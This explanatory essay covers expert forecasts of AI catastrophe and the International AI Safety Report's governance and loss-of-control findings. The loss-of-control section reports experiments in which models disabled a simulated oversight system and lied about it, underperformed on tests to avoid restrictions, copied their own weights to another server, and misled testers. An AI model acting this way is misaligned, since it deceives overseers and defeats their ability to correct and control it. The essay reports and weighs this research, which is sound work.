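Ordinary forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, which works badly for questions about human extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) points out that feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field and that near-term stand-ins for the distant outcome are hard to find. Astral Codex Ten's blog post on the results, *The Extinction Tournament*, also notes that nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. So the organisers mostly paid for things such as arguments that persuaded other participants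 and correct forecasts of smaller events like a limited pandemic.

For dates after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a probability and also predicted the experts' and superforecasters' answers. If the experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2%, someone who had predicted 11% and 3% scored well, regardless of their own view of the risk. The method relies on the hope that people who understand others' views are also good judges of the world. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, there is some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether this extends to long-range ones.

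The tournament had four stages. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's summary of its arguments before making their final forecasts. An AI catastrophe meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction meant AI reducing the population to below 5,000. The table gives the median final answers of the AI experts and the superforecasters.

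| Outcome | Group | By 2030 (%) | By 2050 (%) | By 2100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35 | 5 | 12 |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01 | 0.73 | 2.13 |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02 | 1.1 | 3 |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially moved the other after four months of argument, so the medians before discussion cannot have been very different from those after it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

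Reciprocal scores seem to give only weak support to the lower estimates. The fifth of AI experts with the best scores put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, against 12% for AI experts as a whole, but that fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may predict one another well because they are a small community that has spent years discussing forecasts. If so, their higher scores would be little evidence of good judgement about AI.

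### The arguments in the tournament

The teams' written summaries show that participants disagreed about whether very advanced AI would arrive in time and about how it could kill so many people. Those who doubted it would arrive in time said that simply building larger models might stop working and that earlier predictions about advanced AI had often been wrong. Others replied that recent progress had been faster than forecasters expected.

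Sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone. They argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would gain little from hunting them down. People would also defend themselves, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. Worried participants listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as possible means, and argued that an AI system might need to succeed only once. They said it might try to kill people to avoid being shut down, for example, or might pursue some goal so hard that it used up resources humans need.

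A follow-up survey tested how much of the gap came from different expectations about when advanced AI would arrive. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), described roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, existed by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' figure fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. For extinction by 2200, the experts' median under the same assumption was 7%, a little over twice the superforecasters' 3%. Timing seems to explain part of the disagreement, though the comparison is rough because the follow-up did not define human extinction.

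The two groups agreed more about how to allocate resources. The organisers asked how participants would divide an extra 10,000 dollars, the time of 100 new researchers, and 50 billion dollars in a world that had so far spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. AI received the largest share every time except once, when superforecasters answering after the tournament gave more of the 50 billion to nuclear risk. Favouring AI is consistent with their estimates, because extra money can be better spent on a danger less likely than nuclear war if few people are working on it.

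### An adversarial collaboration

Participants in the tournament may simply not have engaged enough, so in 2023 the institute tried a smaller and more intensive exercise, an adversarial collaboration of the kind that the Delphi researchers later recommended. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the study. The institute chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so the study shows how two opposed camps argue but not how common their views are. The concerned group consisted of subject experts, and the sceptical group consisted mainly of superforecasters.

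Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the exercise in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). At the start, the concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants then each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, reading and discussing one another's arguments and looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their view of the larger risk.

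By the end, the concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The gap narrowed by about a fifth in percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned group's median fell. With so few participants, though, one or two people changing their minds can shift a median by five points. The concerned group still thought the risk was more than 160 times as high as the sceptics did.

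The institute had four hypotheses about why the two sides disagree: they had not engaged properly with each other, they expected different things in the next few years, they expected different things only in the longer run, or their views of the world differed in ways that go well beyond AI. Karger rejects the first because participants could explain the other side's arguments by the end, though he concedes that readers may judge the quality of the debate differently. He also rejects the second, which he regretted most because short-term differences would have made it possible to check who was right. He finds significant evidence for the third and fourth.

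The camps agreed on some large questions. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. For a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and a halving of the population, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%.

Karger concludes that much of the dispute is about when AI becomes dangerous, and a simple calculation supports him. If a 30% risk over a thousand years were spread evenly, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%, which is 27 times the sceptics' initial estimate. Part of the difference comes from the broader set of outcomes, but the sceptics must think that most of the danger lies after 2100. Karger acknowledges that they may also have a different idea of what AI that outperforms humans would be like.

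### Measuring the value of a crux

A good crux has to be capable of changing someone's mind, and its outcome has to be uncertain enough that the change might really happen. Let R be a person's present estimate of the risk, c the probability that the crux event occurs, R₁ the estimate they would hold if it occurred, and R₀ the estimate they would hold if it did not. A simple measure is the expected size of the change:

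value of the crux = c × |R₁ − R| + (1 − c) × |R₀ − R|

If a forecaster's beliefs are consistent, their current risk estimate R must equal c × R₁ + (1 − c) × R₀, where c is the probability they assign to some event, R₁ is their risk estimate if it happens, and R₀ is their estimate if it doesn't. Otherwise, they would already expect their estimate to rise or fall on average once they learn whether the event happened.

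One of the strongest cruxes for the concerned group was whether an independent body such as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, would conclude by 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Consistency then requires an estimate of about 0.091% if it did not happen, and the value of the crux to them is

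0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.009 ≈ 0.018 percentage points

So the sceptics would become ten times as worried if the event happened, yet they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a concerned participant gives the same event a 40% chance and would move from 25% to 34% if it occurred and to 19% if it did not. The value to that person is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.2 points, about 400 times as much.

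Resolving a crux can change people's minds without bringing their forecasts closer together. In this example, the gap starts at 24.9 points. If the event occurs, the gap widens to 33 points, because the concerned person moves further than the sceptic. If it does not occur, the gap narrows to about 18.9. The sceptic is almost certain the event won't occur, and so expects a gap of about 19 points by 2030. The concerned person expects 24.5, almost the same as at the start. If we give the event a probability halfway between their estimates, the expected gap is 21.8 points, about 3 points less than at the start.

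The real cruxes did worse. The best short-term one was expected to close only about one point of the gap. Another crux for the concerned group was whether two major powers would declare war and fight for at least a year before 2030, perhaps because war would speed up military investment in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's replication package, *adversarial-collab*, includes each participant's conditional forecasts, so other researchers can recalculate the values or try a different measure.

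### The LEAP panel

The tournament and the collaboration each captured opinion at one point in time, before most of the recent progress in AI. The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new forecasting questions to experts, superforecasters and the public every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its purpose as mapping the whole range of views and the reasons for them. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts (97 staff of policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

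The ninth wave, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks. It used the tournament's threshold for catastrophe, more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, but collected separate estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' medians.

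| AI progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 (%) | By 2050 (%) | By 2100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08 | 1 | 2 |
| Rapid | 1 | 5 | 10 |

The figures for 2100 are close to the 2022 forecasts of about 2% from superforecasters and 12% from AI experts. This similarity suggests that the camps disagreed partly about the speed of progress. Speed can't be the only reason, because the experts in the tournament remained far more worried than the superforecasters even when both assumed AGI by 2070.

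The two groups now give similar forecasts for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause 100 billion dollars of damage. The public's median was 35%. Most forecasters expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The similarity does not show that the superforecasters have moved toward the experts' view of larger catastrophes, because the threshold here is millions of times lower than the one in the tournament.

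This question also provides a check on *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study. LEAP's experts thought that if such an event happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly 0.62 × 0.25, or 16%, for an event causing at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% by 2030 for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, with a threshold of a million deaths or the same 100 billion dollars. They may have added up losses over several years, whereas LEAP asked about a single event, but the comparison is another reason to think the Delphi figures are high.

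Other forecasts from the same survey wave can be checked sooner. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) in 2025. Experts expected reported losses to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. They also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but this did not count because both models had already been released.

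LEAP's eighth wave covered AGI under a demanding definition: AI that is better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that it existed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median date if that happened was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The tenth and latest wave covered benefits. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes forecasts in which a ten-year rise in life expectancy accompanies rapid progress. Unlike the United Nations surveys, LEAP asks the same panel about both harms and benefits.

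Forecasts of what a panel will conclude are easy to misreport as forecasts of what will happen. An early LEAP question asked what share of panellists would later judge that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the answers as the probability of each kind of progress, then corrected its report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after a reader objected. Someone who predicts that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" might be quite sure that progress will not be rapid and expect that quarter to be wrong.

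### Accuracy so far

By mid-2025, reality had settled 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability that each gave to what actually happened on four tests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Test | Experts (%) | Superforecasters (%) |
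|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25 | 7.2 |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |

The experts were closer every time. But the four results all come from one development, the rapid improvement of language models, so together they are little more evidence than a single success. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. A group that is good at predicting technology in general should also have done well on climate, but there the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost 3.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected 4.50, and the true figure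 was 7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by a factor of 60. Perhaps they were more inclined to expect fast progress of any kind, which happened to be right for AI.

Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple rules that assumed no change or a continuation of current trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still did not beat extending the trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

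Recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is still substantially underestimating AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers LEAP's fourth wave. A government that plans around such a panel's median date for some capability should therefore prepare for it to arrive earlier. It should be slower to raise the panel's estimates of the risk of catastrophe, because benchmarks measure what AI can do, while that risk also depends on what people let AI do and how well they respond.

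### From short-term accuracy to 2100

The organisers had hoped that short-term results would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but so far they have not. Among tournament participants, the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give distinctly higher or lower estimates of risk by 2100 than the least accurate quarter.

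This result does not show that short-term skill is irrelevant. Only a minority of the 38 questions concerned AI, and the groups differed little in accuracy, so a modest link could easily have gone unnoticed. But the result does mean that one cannot dismiss the experts' 12% because superforecasters have better records, or the superforecasters' 2% because they failed to foresee the mathematics gold medal.

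More questions will resolve in 2030, and some could be informative. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 to 0.91) if he doesn't. The forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2030 are even less useful, because both groups overwhelmingly expect none, and that outcome would favour the superforecasters by only 1.003 to one.

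### Why the camps stay apart

Some participants blame the tournament's format. By the time experts and superforecasters exchanged views, they had been at work for months and no longer had to post in the forum. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, and another wanted live conversations instead of comment threads. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The adversarial collaboration corrected many of these faults, but the sceptics still barely changed their views.

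Karger and colleagues argue that participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they could not be proved wrong in their lifetimes. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimate is hard to explain as careful reasoning about AI. The difference between short-run and long-run forecasts is weaker evidence of bias, because someone who thinks that only much more powerful AI is dangerous would honestly forecast low risk for 2030 and high risk for 2100.

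People can also reason well from the same evidence and still disagree widely. Suppose an event is ten times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in a safe one. If it happens, a person who started at 0.1% should rise to about 1%, and a person who started at 25% should rise to about 77%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has tripled. Moving the first person from 0.1% to 25% would take evidence over 300 times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one. Few events before 2030 could provide evidence that strong, which fits the poor performance of the short-term cruxes.

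The opposing camps probably start so far apart partly because they disagree about how fragile the world is. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear disasters. Recruitment may have widened the gap. About 42% of the experts, but 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a prominent cause. Experts willing to spend months debating human extinction may also be unusually open to the idea that it could happen.

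Some of the gap may come from how people handle small numbers. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. A member of the institute's staff thought the effect would be smaller for experts, who mostly had settled views, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. But if asking for percentages raised the experts' estimates by just a factor of ten and left the superforecasters' unchanged, that alone would account for the gap between their medians for 2100. The tournament did not test either group for the effect.

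### Which countries the forecasters represent

The institute's main comparisons sort people by expertise, profession or level of concern, not by country, so they cannot show whether an Indian or Brazilian specialist would side with either camp. The tournament's organisers advertised in English through blogs, Twitter, universities, companies and organisations that study existential risk. Its recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on a forum of the effective altruism movement. LEAP weights its public sample to match the population of the United States. Some of its questions also have a Western focus, such as those on losses reported to the FBI and on restrictions by American, British or EU authorities.

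Where forecasters come from hardly matters for predicting a benchmark score, since the model and the test are the same everywhere. It matters more for the later steps in an argument about catastrophe, such as whether regulators would act on a warning, whether hospitals could cope with an engineered disease, or whether two rival governments would cooperate in a crisis. The camps differ most on these kinds of judgement, and people who have lived under other governments and health systems might give answers that neither camp has considered.

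## The International AI Safety Report

For the International AI Safety Report, a team of scientists reviews the published research on general-purpose AI, with advice from government nominees. Unlike forecasting tournaments, which collect probabilities from people who speak only for themselves, the review does not involve asking anyone for the probability of a disaster.

The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal to chair the report mandated at the Bletchley summit. The interim version, Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, had 75 contributors. The first full edition, Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, had 96, and the second, in 2026, had over 100. Two short updates came out between the full editions.

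### Who decides the wording

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for producing the report. The chair has the final say on its scope, writers and content, including the wording. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit can nominate one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, as can the European Union and the United Nations. The OECD joined them for the first full edition. The panel comments on drafts and should meet at least twice for each edition.

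A nominee can argue that a sentence is wrong, point to missing research or ask for a new topic, but cannot veto anything. The chair and the secretariat (the administrative staff) try to bring the panel to a consensus on the content. If they fail, the chair decides. A nominee who still objects to the near-final version can ask for a footnote or an entry in an appendix.

These rules formally cover only the interim version and the first full edition, but little seems to have changed since. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that the writing team jointly had full discretion over the content.

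According to the UK government, good practice at the IPCC and similar bodies inspired the report's principles. Unlike the IPCC, the report does not require line-by-line approval. Skipping this step saves a lot of time but leaves governments less committed to the findings. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or the governments that supported it.

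For that edition, outside specialists read early drafts in their fields. The writers then prepared a single draft for the advisory panel, senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers considered all the comments and used them "where appropriate", so reviewers, like nominees, could not insist on changes. They used evidence published before December 2025, about two months before the edition appeared.

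Only one nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, recorded a dissent in the interim version. He found the tone too negative and feared that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that the report would then have less influence on policymakers. In a second note, he asked for more on education, democracy and the spread of information, and called the failure to discuss human rights assessments a significant omission.

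Neither full edition lists an appendix of differing views. The writers may have resolved every objection, or officials may prefer to settle a disagreement privately rather than print it beside their country's name. Outsiders have little evidence to tell which explanation is right, because the rules do not require anyone to publish the panel's comments or the writers' replies.

### Loss of control, 2024 to 2026

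Researchers disagree more sharply about loss of control than about most other risks in the report, so this risk is a good example of how the writers handle disagreement.

In the interim report, Bengio and his colleagues described scenarios in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain advanced AI agents, even once it is clear that the agents are causing harm. Experts broadly agreed that the systems of the time posed no significant risk of this kind, but they disagreed about future systems. Some thought such scenarios implausible, some thought them likely, and some thought them improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. According to the report, this disagreement was hard to resolve because there was no agreed method for estimating how likely the scenarios were.

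Much of the evidence in 2024 was mathematical. In models of idealised agents, many agents that plan well enough will gather resources and resist being switched off, because both help them reach their goals. But most of these models assume that the agent's goal is random, whereas developers have considerable influence over the goals of real systems. The report also cited a few cases in which AI systems had learned to create false beliefs in others without being told to.

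They also gave evidence on the other side. Some of the more capable systems had become easier to control as tools for training and oversight improved. Computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet, so an irreversible loss of control need not be a catastrophe.

The first full edition covered the subject in about ten pages, up from three, but its writing period ended on 5 December 2024, too early to include some important evidence. Before publication, the American company OpenAI shared early results for a model called o3, which did much better than any earlier model on several hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front, acknowledging that many experts, including him, had until recently thought one of these results was out of reach. He listed loss of control among the risks the results might affect, and said there was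 not yet enough information to confirm or rule out major new dangers.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published the first short update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* in October, because AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". They described a small number of studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and gave answers that misled the testers about the models' abilities or training objectives. Most of this evidence came from laboratories, and they thought its implications for ordinary use were very uncertain.

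By February 2026 there was much more of it. Bengio and colleagues divide the question into three parts. An AI system would need abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gave it the chance.

The International AI Safety Report describes several experiments on models' abilities. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some switched off a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. Others scored worse than usual on ability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one laboratory study, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computing, and agents lost track of what they were doing on longer tasks.

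A system can acquire a harmful tendency without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location because it had learned a different goal from the one they meant to teach. The setting also affects the risk, since an agent that can rent computers and move money has opportunities to cause harm that a customer service chatbot lacks.

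The International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that experts still disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some think it could plausibly lead to human extinction. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report concludes that the systems studied could not yet cause loss of control, and that there is too little evidence to say how the behaviour seen in the laboratory would carry over to more powerful systems.

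The reported range of opinion hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, but the evidence changed a lot. In 2024 the case for concern rested mainly on theory, and by 2026 it rested partly on experiments that other researchers can try to repeat. This is progress because the two camps, though they remain, can now argue about whether a particular experiment was realistic. For example, a sceptic might object that telling a model to succeed at all costs invites the behaviour, and researchers could rerun the test with milder instructions.

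The definition of loss of control also became narrower, which makes the editions harder to compare. The 2026 report concentrates on severe scenarios in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and it covers gradual over-reliance on AI partly in a separate section on human autonomy. An expert could call loss of control less likely in 2026 than in 2024 just because fewer scenarios count.

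The contributors' own statements about how far they agree present a similar problem. In 2024 and 2025 they wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The 2026 report says only that contributors "differ on some points". The milder wording may mean that views have come closer, but the report's scope had also narrowed and its contributors had changed.

### Evidence instead of probabilities

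The rules for the International AI Safety Report describe it as a synthesis of the scientific literature. The panel does not vote or give estimates, and the interim report warns twice that expert opinion on loss of control cannot replace research.

The 2022 forecasting tournament supports this caution. AI experts and superforecasters gave such different probabilities of catastrophe that a figure from the report's panel would depend heavily on what kind of people governments nominated. Readers can also look up and evaluate an experiment that the report cites, but they can do much less to evaluate an average of 30 people's estimates.

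Another reason is that many of the panel's nominees are officials. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 lists an adviser in the EU's AI Office, France's national coordinator for AI and a technical adviser to Nigeria's minister for the digital economy. An official who privately put the chance of a disaster at 10% might well give a lower number, or none, if their government was trying to attract AI companies. Giving technical comments on a draft is much less awkward for them.

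The main counterargument is that words can hide disagreement in any jointly drafted text. The interim version said that some experts considered loss of control implausible and others considered it likely. If "implausible" means a 0.1% chance and "likely" means 60%, that sentence would be true of an evenly split group, whose average estimate is about 30%. It would also be true of a group in which 95 of 100 experts say 0.1% and five say 60%, whose average is about 3%. A minister would probably want to know which group the report was describing.

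Synthesis also works least well for the newest dangers, because little has been written about them. The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists the lack of estimates of uncertainty as one of the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control. A government deciding how much to spend on the problem will use some probability even if nobody writes it down, and one official's unexamined guess is hardly better than a survey of specialists.

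The 2026 edition takes a step towards quantifying its judgements by including forecasts of AI capabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress. Starting with capabilities was sensible because anyone can check those forecasts within a few years. Bengio could go further by polling the writers and senior advisers anonymously about harms and publishing the full range of answers alongside the text. The nominees would not have to take part, and readers could at least see how many people "some experts" referred to.

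### The United States and the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues note that 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated panel members for the 2026 edition. Thirty countries had nominated members for the first full edition, and the United States is the one that did not do so again.

Officials from the Department of Commerce had held the American seat. One of them, Saif Khan, advised on the first two publications, and the UK government still listed a deputy general counsel from the department in July 2025. The October update also gave the number of countries as 30. When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Department of Commerce did not respond when journalists asked why.

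The reason is therefore unknown. American officials may have disliked something in the text, although the rules allowed them to record an objection without leaving. Or the decision may have had little to do with AI, since the United States also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The administration had already shown its impatience with AI safety at the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). But the United States kept its nominee for at least five months after that speech, so impatience alone does not explain the timing.

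The lack of US endorsement probably had little effect on the text. The panel cannot veto anything, many of the writers work at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all had reviewers. The political loss is greater, because the report is supposed to give governments a common starting point and the country with most of the leading AI companies no longer endorses it. An organiser of international discussions on AI safety told Axios that Americans still take part in them, though not always as officials.

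### Have governments used it?

Governments have helped to publicise the report. Ministers from Britain, South Korea, France and India have written forewords, and Bengio's team timed the long publications for the summits in Seoul, Paris and Delhi. The UK expects panel members to promote the findings in their own countries. For instance, the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) is a web page that presents the first full edition and names the Australians who contributed to it.

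None of this shows that the report changed a decision. According to the press release for the 2026 edition, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), the findings would inform discussions at the Delhi summit, but this was a statement of intent. A budget request or the explanatory notes to a law would be much better evidence if they cited a finding and explained what followed from it.

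The report's influence would be hard to trace because it makes no policy recommendations. A government that requires companies to test models before release might have got the idea from the report, from its own advisers or from a company that already does so. Lead writer Stephen Clare told China Daily that policymakers should prioritize understanding the situation better, wherever they stand on particular policies. The report could achieve this more modest aim without much visible effect on legislation.

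### Independence

Britain has more influence over the report than any other country. It commissioned the work, and its AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) shares the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montréal. The AI Security Institute also produced some of the evidence on loss of control in the 2026 edition. The UK government (2025) says it agreed with the other countries to provide the secretariat until they find a suitable long-term home for the report.

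The chair's role is open to a similar objection. Bengio has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and under the rules he has the final say on every sentence. A reader who thinks such warnings are overblown could reasonably suspect that the text favors his views.

Bengio replies to the first point that the British government agreed to give the scientists complete independence. On the second, the best evidence in his favour is the people he works with. The 2026 writing group includes Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, and the senior advisers include Kapoor's colleague Arvind Narayanan, both well-known critics of predictions of AI catastrophe. The report also includes the sceptics' arguments on loss of control, and its writers judged that the systems they had studied could not cause it. This doesn't prove that the report strikes the right balance, but a chair who wanted to alarm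 people is unlikely to have chosen these colleagues.

Bengio excluded private-sector representatives from the interim version to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's nominee to the panel came from Sony. He then invited companies to submit evidence, because they had driven most of the recent advances and did much of the research on risk. Fourteen companies reviewed the first full edition, and 18 reviewed the second, with OpenAI joining for the second. The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the first, but no Chinese company is on the 2026 list of reviewers.

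Companies that review the report have little direct power over the text because the writers can ignore their comments. Their control over the evidence matters more, since an independent review of published research cannot include test results that companies never published.

The civil society reviewers are also less separate from the writers than their title suggests. At least five organisations, including SaferAI, the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, supplied both a writer and a review of the 2026 edition. The field is small, and the reviewers may have been different people from the writers, but reviewers from the same organisation are likely to share some of the writer's assumptions.

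### Scope and lower-income countries

Seoighe's request for broader coverage had mixed results. The first full edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and the concentration of the AI market. The second has none of these, because the writers limited it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that a review is most useful where scientific understanding is weakest, and that the narrower report complements the broader work of the new United Nations panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs.

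This is a reasonable division of labour, but it affects how urgent each problem looks. The 2026 edition has eight pages on loss of control, which has not happened, and no section on biased decisions, which already harm people. The report does not claim that loss of control matters more, but a minister who reads only this edition may infer that from the contents page.

Coverage of lower-income countries followed the same pattern. Bengio conceded that the interim version had said too little about the "AI divide", the unequal spread of AI's benefits, and promised more coverage. The first full edition included a section on the divide in AI research and development, which reported that 56% of notable general-purpose models in 2023 came from the United States and warned that poorer countries could become dependent on a few foreign companies. The second edition did not include this section.

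Some of the subject is still covered elsewhere in that edition. Bengio and colleagues estimate that less than 10% of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with more than half in some countries. They cite a study in which AI adds more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. India's minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes in his foreword that for the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and to how ready institutions are, and he asks for fair access to computing power and data.

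The panel includes nominees from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines, but nominees only comment. Almost all the people who choose the studies and draft the text work at European and North American institutions. One exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing.

This imbalance matters even when the scope is narrowed to frontier risks. The International AI Safety Report cautions that risks may take different forms in different countries, depending on infrastructure and institutions. In the October update, Bengio and colleagues added that most tests of AI models are in English only, so the results may overstate what the models can do in other languages. A nominee from Nairobi can point out that a safeguard has never been tested in Swahili, but the writers cannot synthesise evidence on the problem if nobody has published a study.

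## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

Governments appoint the scientists on the United Nations' scientific panel but have no formal say over what those scientists write. For the International AI Safety Report, by contrast, governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote. Each year, the panel is to summarize existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Its summaries should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The panel can also publish shorter briefs on particular themes.

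The resolution excludes military matters, a large part of the subject, from the panel's work. The panel therefore cannot assess the use of AI in armed conflict, to which experts from outside the Western European and Others Group (WEOG) gave their highest rating in the UN's 2024 poll.

### Choosing 40 scientists

In May 2025, negotiators were considering a committee of 20 to choose the panel's members, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. States would have elected half of the committee, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the rest. That plan was dropped, and Secretary-General António Guterres put out an open call instead, which drew more than 2,600 applicants. Three UN bodies (the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies) then reviewed the candidates, according to the United Nations'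 *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Guterres proposed 40 names, and the General Assembly voted on the list.

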